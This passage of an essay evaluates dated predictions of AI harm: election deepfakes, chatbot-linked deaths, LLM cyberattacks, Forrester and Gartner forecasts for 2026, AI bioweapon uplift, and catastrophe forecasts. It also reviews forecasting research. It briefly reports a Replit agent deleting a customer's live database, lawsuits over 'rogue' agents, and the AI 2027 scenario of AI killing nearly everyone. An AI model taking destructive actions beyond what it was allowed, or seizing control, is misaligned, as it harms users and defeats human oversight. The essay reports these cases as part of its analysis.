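Poynter (2018) reported on the Belgian video, whose makers hoped it would do well on social media. Diggit Magazine's *Deep fakes* gives the audience for the Pelosi video. ZME Science's *India's first political deepfake during elections is deeply concerning* describes how India's BJP altered a speech by Tiwari, one of its politicians, so that he seemed to speak English and Haryanvi, and spread the altered versions through thousands of WhatsApp groups.

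For Crootof to be right, a serious deepfake had to appear in a campaign by the end of 2018 and reach 2 million views before anyone debunked it. If the deepfake, the views and the lack of debunking each had a 50% chance and were independent, the chance of all three would be only 12.5%. But the last two work against each other, because a video with millions of viewers attracts people who check it.

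A deepfake can also do harm that terms like these miss, because they require successful deception. For *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed people in Britain versions of the Obama video. The deceptive versions left viewers uncertain more often than misled, and the uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media.

### The elections of 2024

By 2024 good deepfakes had become much cheaper to make, and more than half the world's population lived in countries with national elections that year. In January the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation, including AI-generated misinformation, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Before India's general election, the Indian research group SPRF (2024) wrote that parties may use deepfakes to flatter their own candidates and to spread lies about opponents, mainly in closed groups on WhatsApp and Telegram.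 Neither the ranking nor SPRF's statement predicted a particular event.

Some of the predicted harm did happen. Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. The political consultant behind the call later faced a $6 million fine. But Biden won the primary easily, and nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of any national election that year.

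The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases, collected by WIRED, of AI-made political content from the 2024 elections. In half the cases, the makers did not intend to deceive anyone. Some campaigns, for example, used AI to translate speeches, as the BJP had done in Delhi. For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections.

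This is good evidence that deepfakes did not overwhelm public debate in 2024, but weaker evidence about whether they had smaller effects. Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, and WIRED could only collect fakes that somebody had noticed. Journalists and fact-checkers see little of what people share in closed WhatsApp groups, where SPRF expected most of the damage.

Even when a fake is well known, it can be hard to tell whether it changed an election. In September 2023, two days before Slovakia voted, a fake recording spread in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the election. His party came second, and researchers still can't say whether it would have won without the recording, because they don't know how the people who heard it would otherwise have voted.

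### A first death linked to a chatbot

Marcus made a prediction with the same difficulty. In an article he wrote in August 2022 and WIRED published that December, he said that in 2023 "we may well see our first death by chatbot". *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, which he wrote after the event, restated this as a prediction that we "would see" such a death and counted it as having come true. "May well" is weaker than "would" but stronger than the "could" in his warning about misinformation, and the prediction specified a year. It's reasonable to treat it as a forecast of somewhat more than 50%.

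At the end of March 2023, newspapers reported that a Belgian man, whom they called Pierre, had killed himself after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot named Eliza. Eliza ran on GPT-J, an open-source language model, although some headlines blamed ChatGPT. Pierre's widow was convinced he would still be alive without the chatbot. Marcus noted that Pierre's psychiatrist also thought the chatbot was partly responsible, and that no competent professional would have responded as it did in the last conversation. But Marcus accepted that Pierre had already been vulnerable and that nobody could fully establish the cause, a problem he had expected when he made the prediction.

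The prediction came true within three months if a death counts when someone close to the person blames a chatbot, but nobody knows whether it meets the stricter test that the person would have lived without the chatbot. One of Marcus's readers asked how the case differs from Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which people blamed for a wave of suicides after 1774. Marcus had pointed to scale and to people's intimacy with chatbots. Those are good reasons to worry about chatbots in general, but they don't show what caused one man's death.

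The suicide rate shows how much easier the loose version was to fulfil. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. Among a million regular chatbot users with that average risk, about 90 would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of those 90 would have talked to it about their problems shortly before. Millions of people tried chatbots in 2023, so a death that somebody could link to one was very likely. Marcus deserves some credit for seeing this before ChatGPT existed, but the fact that the loose version came true is poor evidence that chatbots cause deaths. Better evidence would include the conversations themselves or a comparison with similar people who did not use chatbots.

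Such deaths can also become public long after the deadline. Wikipedia's *Deaths linked to chatbots* lists a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who died in November 2023 after extensive conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Her family sued in 2025. Someone who rejected the Belgian case and marked the prediction as failed on 1 January 2024 might have had to reverse that almost two years later. If Marcus meant 60%, his Brier score is 0.16 when either death counts and 0.36 when neither does.

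### Two questions that resolved No

Forecasters on Metaculus thought larger harms were very unlikely. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked whether a major attack would use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, "in some important way" before 2025. The final forecast of its 132 participants was 0.4%. Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The final forecast of the 84 participants was 0.5%. Both questions resolved No.

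The second question set a clear threshold of $1 billion and also specified a cause, which turned out to matter. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounded flights and cost large American firms an estimated $5.4 billion. The damage passed the threshold, but it came from an ordinary software error and not an attack. The cause was easy to establish, as it had not been for Rees and Pinker with Covid-19. The first question was harder to judge because "major" and "important" were vague and attackers seldom disclose which tools they used.

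The two forecasts have nearly perfect Brier scores, 0.000016 and 0.000025, but two results are very little evidence about calibration. If each event had had a 50% chance, both questions would still have resolved No a quarter of the time. Even a 77% chance for each event can't be ruled out at the 95% confidence level, since 0.23² is about 5%. Showing with the same confidence that events given a 0.5% chance happen no more often than that would take about 600 independent questions, all resolving No. These two questions weren't independent, because both depended on how useful AI was to attackers in the same period.

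The final forecasts were also the easiest to make, because little time remained for the events to happen. When the cyberattack question opened in September 2023, an attacker had 15 months left. A forecaster who gave the event a 10% chance then, assumed a constant risk per day and lowered the number as time passed would have reached 0.4% with about 17 days to go. A final figure that low can come from someone who was quite worried at the start. The earlier forecasts would be a much better test, because people need warnings while there is still time to act.

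### Small harms and large ones

The smallest harm predicted, a single death linked to a chatbot, was also the only one that happened by its predicted date. Destruction by nanoweapons did not happen, and neither did anything that clearly fits Musk's warning. Much of this difference comes from how little Marcus's prediction required. It would come true with one death among millions of users, while a billion-dollar attack requires capable attackers, a vulnerable target and failed defences at the same time.

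The size of the predicted harm does not fully explain the results. A misleading video is a smaller harm than a blackout, but no video met Crootof's terms by her deadline. She had the right technology in mind but gave it only half a year to spread. Marcus's prediction did well partly because it did not require proof that AI caused the harm. If it had, the record might contain no confirmed successes.

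Small harms are also easier to miss than large ones, so counts of them taken soon after a deadline will tend to be too low. A national blackout is public knowledge within minutes, but the Colorado girl's death took almost two years to become widely known as a possible case of AI harm.

Early small harms are weak evidence that large ones will follow, because the two can have different causes. A chatbot that gives bad advice to a vulnerable person is not a step towards an attack on the power grid. But small harms can add up. Marcus wrote in 2023 that there might be hundreds or thousands more incidents like the Belgian one. Their combined death toll could then exceed that of many disasters, but it would not fulfil a prediction of a single event that kills a thousand people.

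## AI harm predicted for 2025, 2026 and later

In October 2025 Forrester and Gartner, two firms that sell research and advice to companies, each predicted harm from AI in 2026. As of 5 December 2026, both predictions had less than four weeks left. Neither firm gave a probability, and both left important terms undefined.

### A breach and a dismissal

Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecast that a company's use of AI agents would cause a public breach and that employees would lose their jobs as a result. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as answering customers or changing records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* took "public breach" to mean a data breach that a company discloses, and attributed the prediction to analyst Paddy Harrington.

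The prediction concerns a company's own agents, so attacks by criminals who use AI agents do not count. This excludes a case from the following month, when Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations. Another well-known case came too early, and it destroyed data without exposing them. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database.

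Lawsuits against OpenAI provide a possible candidate from 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight American states sued the company in October, partly over "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes. The states cited OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Iowa added a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. This is closer to what Forrester described, but a developer's test is arguably not a deployment, and a lawsuit does not establish that anyone lost a job.

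Requiring dismissals makes the prediction harder to fulfil, but the number of companies using agents makes it easier. If agents caused 20 public breaches in a year, for example, and each had a 5% chance of leading to a dismissal, the chance of at least one such case would be 64%. One documented case would prove Forrester right. However, employers seldom explain why a person left, so outsiders might never hear of such a case, and the lack of a famous one wouldn't prove the prediction wrong.

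Forrester's own account of such breaches also makes the cause harder to judge. It argued that they come from "a cascade of failures" and that companies would look for scapegoats. If so, a company could dismiss an engineer over a breach in which an agent was only one of several causes. The prediction should stay unscored until somebody identifies a case that meets both conditions.

### From 1,000 claims to 2,000

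Gartner set a numerical threshold for its prediction but changed it. On 21 October 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that "death by AI" legal claims would exceed 1,000 by the end of 2026 because of insufficient safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *Gartner predicts AI will upend job markets, trigger lawsuits* (2025) reported the same number that day, and Gartner repeated it in Australia on 22 October. A conference page on Gartner's website still listed the threshold as 1,000 on 17 November.

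By 2 April 2026, when Gartner (2026) published advice about AI insurance, the threshold was 2,000 claims worldwide. By July the firm had also changed the figure to 2,000 in its October release, which kept its original date and carried no correction notice. It had also lowered another prediction in that release, about payments that software can control, from 22% of transactions to 20%.

Gartner's first figure was 1,000, so a fair assessment should use that one. Forecasters may revise their numbers, but they should date the revision. Otherwise a reader in 2027 will think Gartner chose 2,000 in October 2025, which would matter if the true count fell between the two figures.

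The number of publicly recorded cases is far below both figures. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a law professor's blog that tracks American lawsuits against AI companies, listed 13 product liability suits on 7 November 2025, seven of them filed the day before. It later reported two more suits, one over a murder and one over a suicide, in which ChatGPT and Google's Gemini allegedly played a part. Edelson (2026), a law firm that represents plaintiffs, filed seven suits in April 2026 for families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bernard and Hendrix add four that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed in October.

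That makes at least 26 suits. The true number is higher, since Tech Justice Law had already filed a dozen against OpenAI, and the blog's list of 13 probably includes only some of them. But more than 97% of all claims would have to be missing from this count for Gartner's original prediction to be right. As a rough check, Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026) counted just over 100 lawsuits of every kind against AI companies by June 2026, most of them about copyright.

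Many of the 26 suits do not involve a death. A San Francisco judge combined 13 ChatGPT cases in January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The order, San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes the Fox, Shamblin, Madden and Brooks suits, but the blog lists only Fox and Shamblin as involving suicide. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits together, about the death of a 15-year-old and harm to mental health.

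To reach Gartner's number, the count of cases would also have had to double about every two months. The blog had listed six product liability cases before the seven new suits in November 2025, and the count would have had to go from six to 1,000 in a little over 14 months. It took most of a year to double from 13 to 26. Gartner may have had a wider group of claims in mind, but it published no starting count, so nobody could tell how much growth it was predicting.

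### Can anyone check the number?

Gartner's prediction has almost certainly failed if it covers only public lawsuits that blame an AI company for a death. SiliconANGLE read it more broadly, as covering everything from accidents with self-driving vehicles to bad medical recommendations. Gartner's *AI’s Influence Runs Deeper Than You Think* mentions healthcare, finance and public safety.

No worldwide register records whether AI played a part in a claim, and many claims end in private settlements before anyone files a suit. It is also unclear whether to count suits or people, and the two totals could be very different. The Tumbler Ridge shooting led to seven suits, while a single class action can represent thousands of people.

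A broad definition might make the prediction correct, but could also make it trivial. If a claim counts whenever any automated system contributed to a death, there may already have been more than 1,000 before Gartner published. In that case, the prediction was already true and provided no information about 2026.

Claims are also a poor measure of harm, because anyone can file one. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed court files for an app company and found that by 25 October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Chatbots may still have caused deaths, since courts are slow and companies often settle. Even if Gartner had been right about the number of claims, the number of deaths AI caused would still be unknown.

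Both firms promoted their own services alongside their predictions. Forrester followed its prediction with advice to adopt its own security framework and an offer of guidance sessions for clients. Gartner told companies to set up contingency funds for AI incidents, used its prediction to promote a report on AI insurance, and asked readers to contact the firm to see all ten of that year's predictions. A memorable number published in October attracts customers, and few of them will check it 14 months later. Readers therefore have reason to ask for the evidence behind a number, and Gartner offered only a general reference to "observable signals" and its experts' insight.

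### Biological attack: ability and use

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could so far help with only some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon. Without safeguards, he said, there was a substantial risk that AI systems would "fill in all the missing pieces" in two to three years, giving many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

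Amodei's prediction was for July 2025 to July 2026. No large biological attack is publicly known to have happened in that time, but this does not make him wrong, because he predicted an ability rather than an attack. He also called it a risk, gave no probability, and made it conditional on a lack of safeguards.

The evidence on what AI models can do partly supports him. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make such a weapon. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this. It also had mixed incentives, since it wanted to sell the model and its chief executive had made the warning.

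A study by the Forecasting Research Institute provides a better test. The institute reported in July 2025 that it had asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of people causing, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The institute then asked how the risk would change if AI reached certain abilities. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% a year if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

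Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. Further testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025, a few months after they answered, so they were wrong by at least five years about their own field. Amodei, who had been looking at how fast the models improved, came much closer.

The experts' condition had been met by 2025, but the risk was not necessarily 1.5% a year by then. They gave that estimate while imagining a world several years away, in which AI would probably have improved in many other ways too. If the test was easier than they thought, passing it is weaker evidence of danger. If it was as hard as they thought, AI is progressing much faster than they expected, and the other abilities may arrive early as well. Only a new survey could show which of these the experts believe.

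The test consisted of written questions about laboratory problems. A novice who gets an expert answer still has to obtain the virus, grow it, avoid infecting himself and escape notice. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and still sprayed a harmless strain of anthrax over Tokyo. Good advice might have corrected that mistake, which is a reason to take Amodei's warning seriously. It would not have removed every other obstacle.

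The lack of an epidemic since April 2025 is almost no evidence about whether the experts' higher estimate is right. If the risk were 1.5% a year, the chance of no epidemic in the following 20 months would be 97% to 98%. It would take about 200 years without an epidemic to reject that rate at the usual 95% level. That is too long to wait, and the estimate matters even though it is small, because an extra 1.2 percentage points of annual risk of an event that kills at least 100,000 people means at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

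The experts also thought that governments and companies could remove most of the added risk. If developers protected their models against misuse and suppliers had to screen orders for synthetic DNA, the median estimate fell to 0.4% a year. If no attacks occur, it may therefore be because the safeguards worked, because few people wanted to attack, or because a rare event did not happen.

### Larger disasters, later deadlines

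Metaculus forecasters have considered a more general kind of accident. In early 2025, they gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. With seven years left, that implied a risk of about 21% a year, far higher than in any other numerical forecast here.

If nothing had happened by December 2026 and forecasters still assumed the same annual hazard, their forecast should have fallen to about 69%. A forecast still at 80% would imply a hazard of about 27% a year over the remaining time.

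The resolution criteria are stricter than the summary suggests. The AI has to behave unexpectedly, so an attack ordered by a person doesn't count. Neither does a disaster caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. But investigators of accidents nearly always find some negligence. Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 automatic emails before the firm's trading program lost $460 million. If an AI system caused a larger loss in a similar way, people could argue for months over whether it had malfunctioned or its owners had failed to monitor it.

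A companion question raises the threshold to 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. In October 2024, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record in forecasting competitions, cited a Metaculus forecast of 25% for it. The death threshold is ten times that of the smaller question and the damage threshold is 200 times as high, so a disaster would more easily meet the larger question's threshold through deaths than through damage.

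Seven members of Samotsvety each estimated the chance that various causes would kill over a million people in a single year within the next ten years. Their combined estimates were 23% for war, 22% for a natural pandemic, 10% for AI and 2.2% for biological weapons.

The combined figure of about 10% does not show how much the members disagreed. Six members gave estimates for AI of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, so the highest was 40 times the lowest. The group combined them by taking the geometric mean of the odds. A simple average would have given 17%.

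One member showed how they reached 40%. They gave superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. They put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it didn't, which gives a total of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. They counted wars in which AI played a large part, but another member was unsure whether such wars should count. The estimates therefore differ partly because the forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they answered slightly different questions.

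Samotsvety's categories also overlap. A biological weapon invented by AI and used by an army in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. This is sensible for estimating the risk from each danger, but adding up the probabilities would count the same deaths several times.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI researchers during 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the developers slow down and people stay in control.

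A detailed scenario is easy to compare with events, but it shouldn't be scored like a forecast, because every added detail makes the whole story less likely and the group did not claim that its exact sequence was probable. Humanity's survival beyond 2030 would refute the story's worse ending, but not the view that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe a few years later. The group has since moved its dates for the automation of AI research both later and earlier. Revising a forecast is good practice, as long as critics and supporters both score the version that was current at the time.

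The same month, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a competing view, *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that AI will change the economy over decades because organisations adopt even very capable tools slowly. They have also argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, since there is no comparable event to count and no accepted theory to derive a number from. The objection is reasonable, but they give no probability of their own, so no outcome can show that they forecast better than the people they criticise.

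The table lists the predictions that are still open. Gary Gensler's deadline for an AI-driven financial crisis, October 2033, also lies ahead.

| Prediction | Deadline | Probability and date | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester: a company's AI agents cause a public breach and dismissals | End of 2026 | None | Not available |
| Gartner: over 1,000 "death by AI" claims, later raised to 2,000 | End of 2026 | None | Not available |
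| *AI 2027*, worse ending: AI kills nearly everyone | 2030 | None | Not available |
| Metaculus: AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | End of 2031 | 80%, early 2025 | 21% |
| Metaculus: the same, with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | End of 2031 | 25%, October 2024 | 4% |
| Samotsvety: AI causes over a million deaths in one year | October 2034 | 10%, October 2024 | 1.0% |
| Samotsvety: biological weapons do the same | October 2034 | 2.2%, October 2024 | 0.2% |

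Samotsvety's threshold for AI deaths is 1,000 times that of the larger Metaculus question, but its probability is only two and a half times lower. This is partly because Samotsvety's forecast has a longer deadline and includes wars. The forecasters also seem to think that if AI causes a disaster, it could easily be an enormous one. Among ordinary industrial accidents, by contrast, the largest are far rarer than moderate ones.

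### Does faster progress make old false alarms irrelevant?

People who expect a catastrophe soon can argue that earlier false alarms are a poor guide, because AI is improving much faster than the technologies those alarms were about. The virology test is good evidence for this view. The experts expected too little of AI, and someone who had learned from Wiener's or Yudkowsky's predictions to discount bold dates would have made the same mistake.

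Estimates based on past years usually assume that the risk stays roughly constant. Suppose instead that the chance of an AI disaster is 1% this year and doubles every year. The chance of getting through the first two years without one is 97%, compared with 98% if the risk stays at 1%. Over five years, however, the total risk is 28%, compared with 5%. Two years without a disaster are therefore very weak evidence against a rising risk, and people who expect the risk to rise are right not to be reassured by them.

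Skeptics can reply that harm has not kept pace with technical ability. Industry adopted the computer control that Wiener described, but the mass unemployment he predicted did not follow. Convincing deepfakes became cheap, but nobody has shown that one decided a national election in 2024. AI matched the virologists at least five years earlier than predicted, and no known epidemic followed. Gartner expected harm, or at least lawsuits about it, to grow as quickly as the technology, but its forecast was almost 40 times the number of suits that are easy to find.

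The delay may not last, because its causes could change. A disaster usually needs several things to go wrong, and better AI may change only one of them. For example, an attack might succeed only if the attacker solves the technical problems and also obtains the materials without being caught. If the chances are 10% and 1%, the attack succeeds one time in 1,000. AI that raises the first chance to 90% makes success nine times as likely, but the attack still fails more than 99% of the time. It can therefore be correct both to warn that the danger has grown ninefold and to expect the next attempt to fail.

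The skeptics' reply weakens if AI starts to remove the other obstacles too. An agent that could find careless suppliers, place the orders and guide a novice through each failed experiment would raise both chances. A forecaster who wants to use the past delay between ability and harm should list the steps that still depend on people and check each year whether they still do.

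## What separated calibrated predictions from the rest

No one has scored enough dated predictions of disaster to learn which habits make them accurate. But researchers have scored many thousands of forecasts about politics and technology, including a few about weapons, epidemics and AI. Their results can help explain the historical cases, though most of the forecasts covered only the next few months or years.

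### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania, began running forecasting tournaments in the mid-1980s. By 2003 he had analysed more than 82,000 predictions from 284 experts in politics, universities, business and journalism, according to WNYC's *The Guessing Game*. The experts chose from fixed sets of answers, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. This let him compare them with random guessing, which he pictured as a chimpanzee throwing darts.

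The experts were badly overconfident. When they were 90% sure of an event, it happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. Those 90% forecasts would get an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time. Forecasts of 70% would have scored 0.21.

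Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that knowing a subject raised the experts' confidence more than their accuracy, and that simple rules that projected the recent past forward predicted better than the experts did. Accuracy was related to how the experts thought. Tetlock called experts who explained everything with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who combined many smaller ideas "foxes". Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

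One reason is that foxes changed their minds more when events surprised them. They shifted their beliefs about 59% as far as they should have, given their own earlier odds, while hedgehogs shifted only 19% as far, according to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*. In a made-up example, an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives some event a 10% chance, while the rival theory gives it 60%. If the event happens, the expert's confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 40%. A typical fox would drop to about 56%, and a hedgehog to about 72%.

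Many people who predict disasters have one big idea, but so do many who dismiss them. Tetlock mentions both "doomster" and "boomster" hedgehogs.

When Tetlock's book came out in 2005, few of the forecasts he had collected for ten or more years ahead had come due. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, have since scored experts' 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise may help more with some technological dangers than the book's results implied, perhaps because a weapons programme takes years and a specialist can follow its progress.

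### The intelligence tournaments

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, started a larger tournament. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made on 199 questions over two years. The questions were precise. One was whether China would have a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012, defined as at least 20 infections and five casualties.

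The participants averaged 0.30 on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, while spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53. Someone who is always 80% sure, and right 80% of the time, scores 0.32, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The differences between participants also lasted, which luck alone would not produce. Mellers and her colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions, and the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart on the remaining questions.

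How often people updated their forecasts had the strongest link with accuracy, a correlation of about 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect link. Working in a team had a correlation of 0.30, intelligence and political knowledge 0.22 each, training in probability 0.17, and open-minded thinking 0.10. People who spent longer on their forecasts also did better. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy between people. Frequent updating may be partly a sign of interest in the questions, but teams and training probably did improve the forecasts, because the researchers assigned them at random. The training taught people to look first at how often similar events had happened, and to average several estimates.

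Participants also said whether they thought of themselves as foxes or hedgehogs, and their answers did not predict their accuracy. A single question is a crude measure of how someone thinks, but the result is a reason to give little weight to forecasters' descriptions of themselves as open-minded.

The organisers put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that these teams stayed accurate for two years across hundreds of questions instead of slipping back towards the average.

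These tournaments show that some people forecast better than others, but only over short periods. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and participants saw new scores whenever one closed. Someone who forecasts reactor meltdowns may get that kind of feedback only once or twice in a career.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on disasters. According to its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Over four stages, they made and discussed forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, with rewards for accuracy and for persuading others. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

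Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than educated members of the public. The gap between the best and worst superforecaster and expert groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

That weakens an earlier argument about biological disasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) favoured the superforecasters' lower estimates, partly because of evidence on the two groups' track records, which it admitted was scant. It also noted that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The new scores do not refute this second reason, but predicting other people's forecasts is different from predicting epidemics.

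Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or another that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. The "no change" rule has an unfair advantage on such questions. Suppose 38 independent disasters each have a 5% chance. There is a 14% chance that none happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while a forecaster who correctly said 5% every time gets 0.0025. If each disaster has a 1% chance, the rule gets a perfect score 68% of the time. Losing to the rule is therefore some evidence against people who expect a great deal of change within two or three years, but not evidence that disasters are impossible.

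The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the "no change" rule, and they did not beat trend extension. A government that wants an estimate of accident risk should therefore ask a group and take the median answer. But a median cannot remove an error that nearly all the forecasters make, as they did on AI.

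| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

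Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results all depend on how fast AI improved, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Forecasters who expected AI to develop slowly may therefore have dated AI disasters too late, but a measure of what AI can do, such as a medal in mathematics, can't show how often it will cause harm.

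The same forecasters who underestimated some technologies were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000. Shifting every predicted date in the same direction would not correct both kinds of error.

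*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views about the distant future to trust, but forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought these disasters were. One of the extinction estimates may still be many times too high, but 38 questions are not enough to tell which.

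Those percentages warrant care for other reasons too. Readers of the announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out. When a survey asked the public about extinction in odds rather than percentages, the estimates fell by a factor of about a million. More practiced participants would probably have been more consistent, but nobody had tested them.

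### Forecasts decades ahead

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found little he could use. He explains that most old forecasts were vague, gave no probability, and came from exercises with no plan to check them. One 1964 forecast was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Others were specific, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, but population changes slowly, so nobody can tell how much skill the forecast took without comparing it to one made by a simple rule.

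In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) examined a famous set of 100 forecasts from a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A panel of eight experts had rated each forecast on a five-point scale, and about 45% counted as accurate. The forecast about business use of computers was rated among the most accurate, and the one about human hibernation among the least. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener expected 90% to 95% of the forecasts to come true. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with that share of the list, and they gave odds as high as 83% for a separate list of less likely inventions.

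If the two men meant 90% for each prediction, their average Brier score was about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser is cautious about this conclusion. The two men also denied in the book that they were trying to predict anything in particular, many entries were ambiguous, and the judges often disagreed. Even on a generous reading, they were too sure that inventions would arrive on time. Predictions of disaster from a technology that does not yet exist contain the same error, as Yudkowsky's forecast of nanotechnology did.

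Dan Luu, a programmer, graded the predictions of well-known futurists listed on Wikipedia and found that all had poor records. Ray Kurzweil's supporters credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu checked the list they cite and found 7%. Michio Kaku scored 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Forecasters with better records knew their subjects deeply and learned from their errors, while the weak ones applied a few big ideas to everything and seldom examined their past mistakes.

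Luu admits that the comparison has a serious flaw. Since nobody on the independent list did well, Luu chose the better forecasters from memory, and may have remembered them because they were right. Simple percentages also don't reflect how hard each prediction was. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims, which is a sensible way to win bets but would miss every disaster.

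Few forecasts of human-level AI have been tested this way so far. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey they cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Some of the 69-year gap is the time employers would need to adopt the machines, but the reviewers add that rephrasing a question about the same event can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

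### Five features of the historical cases

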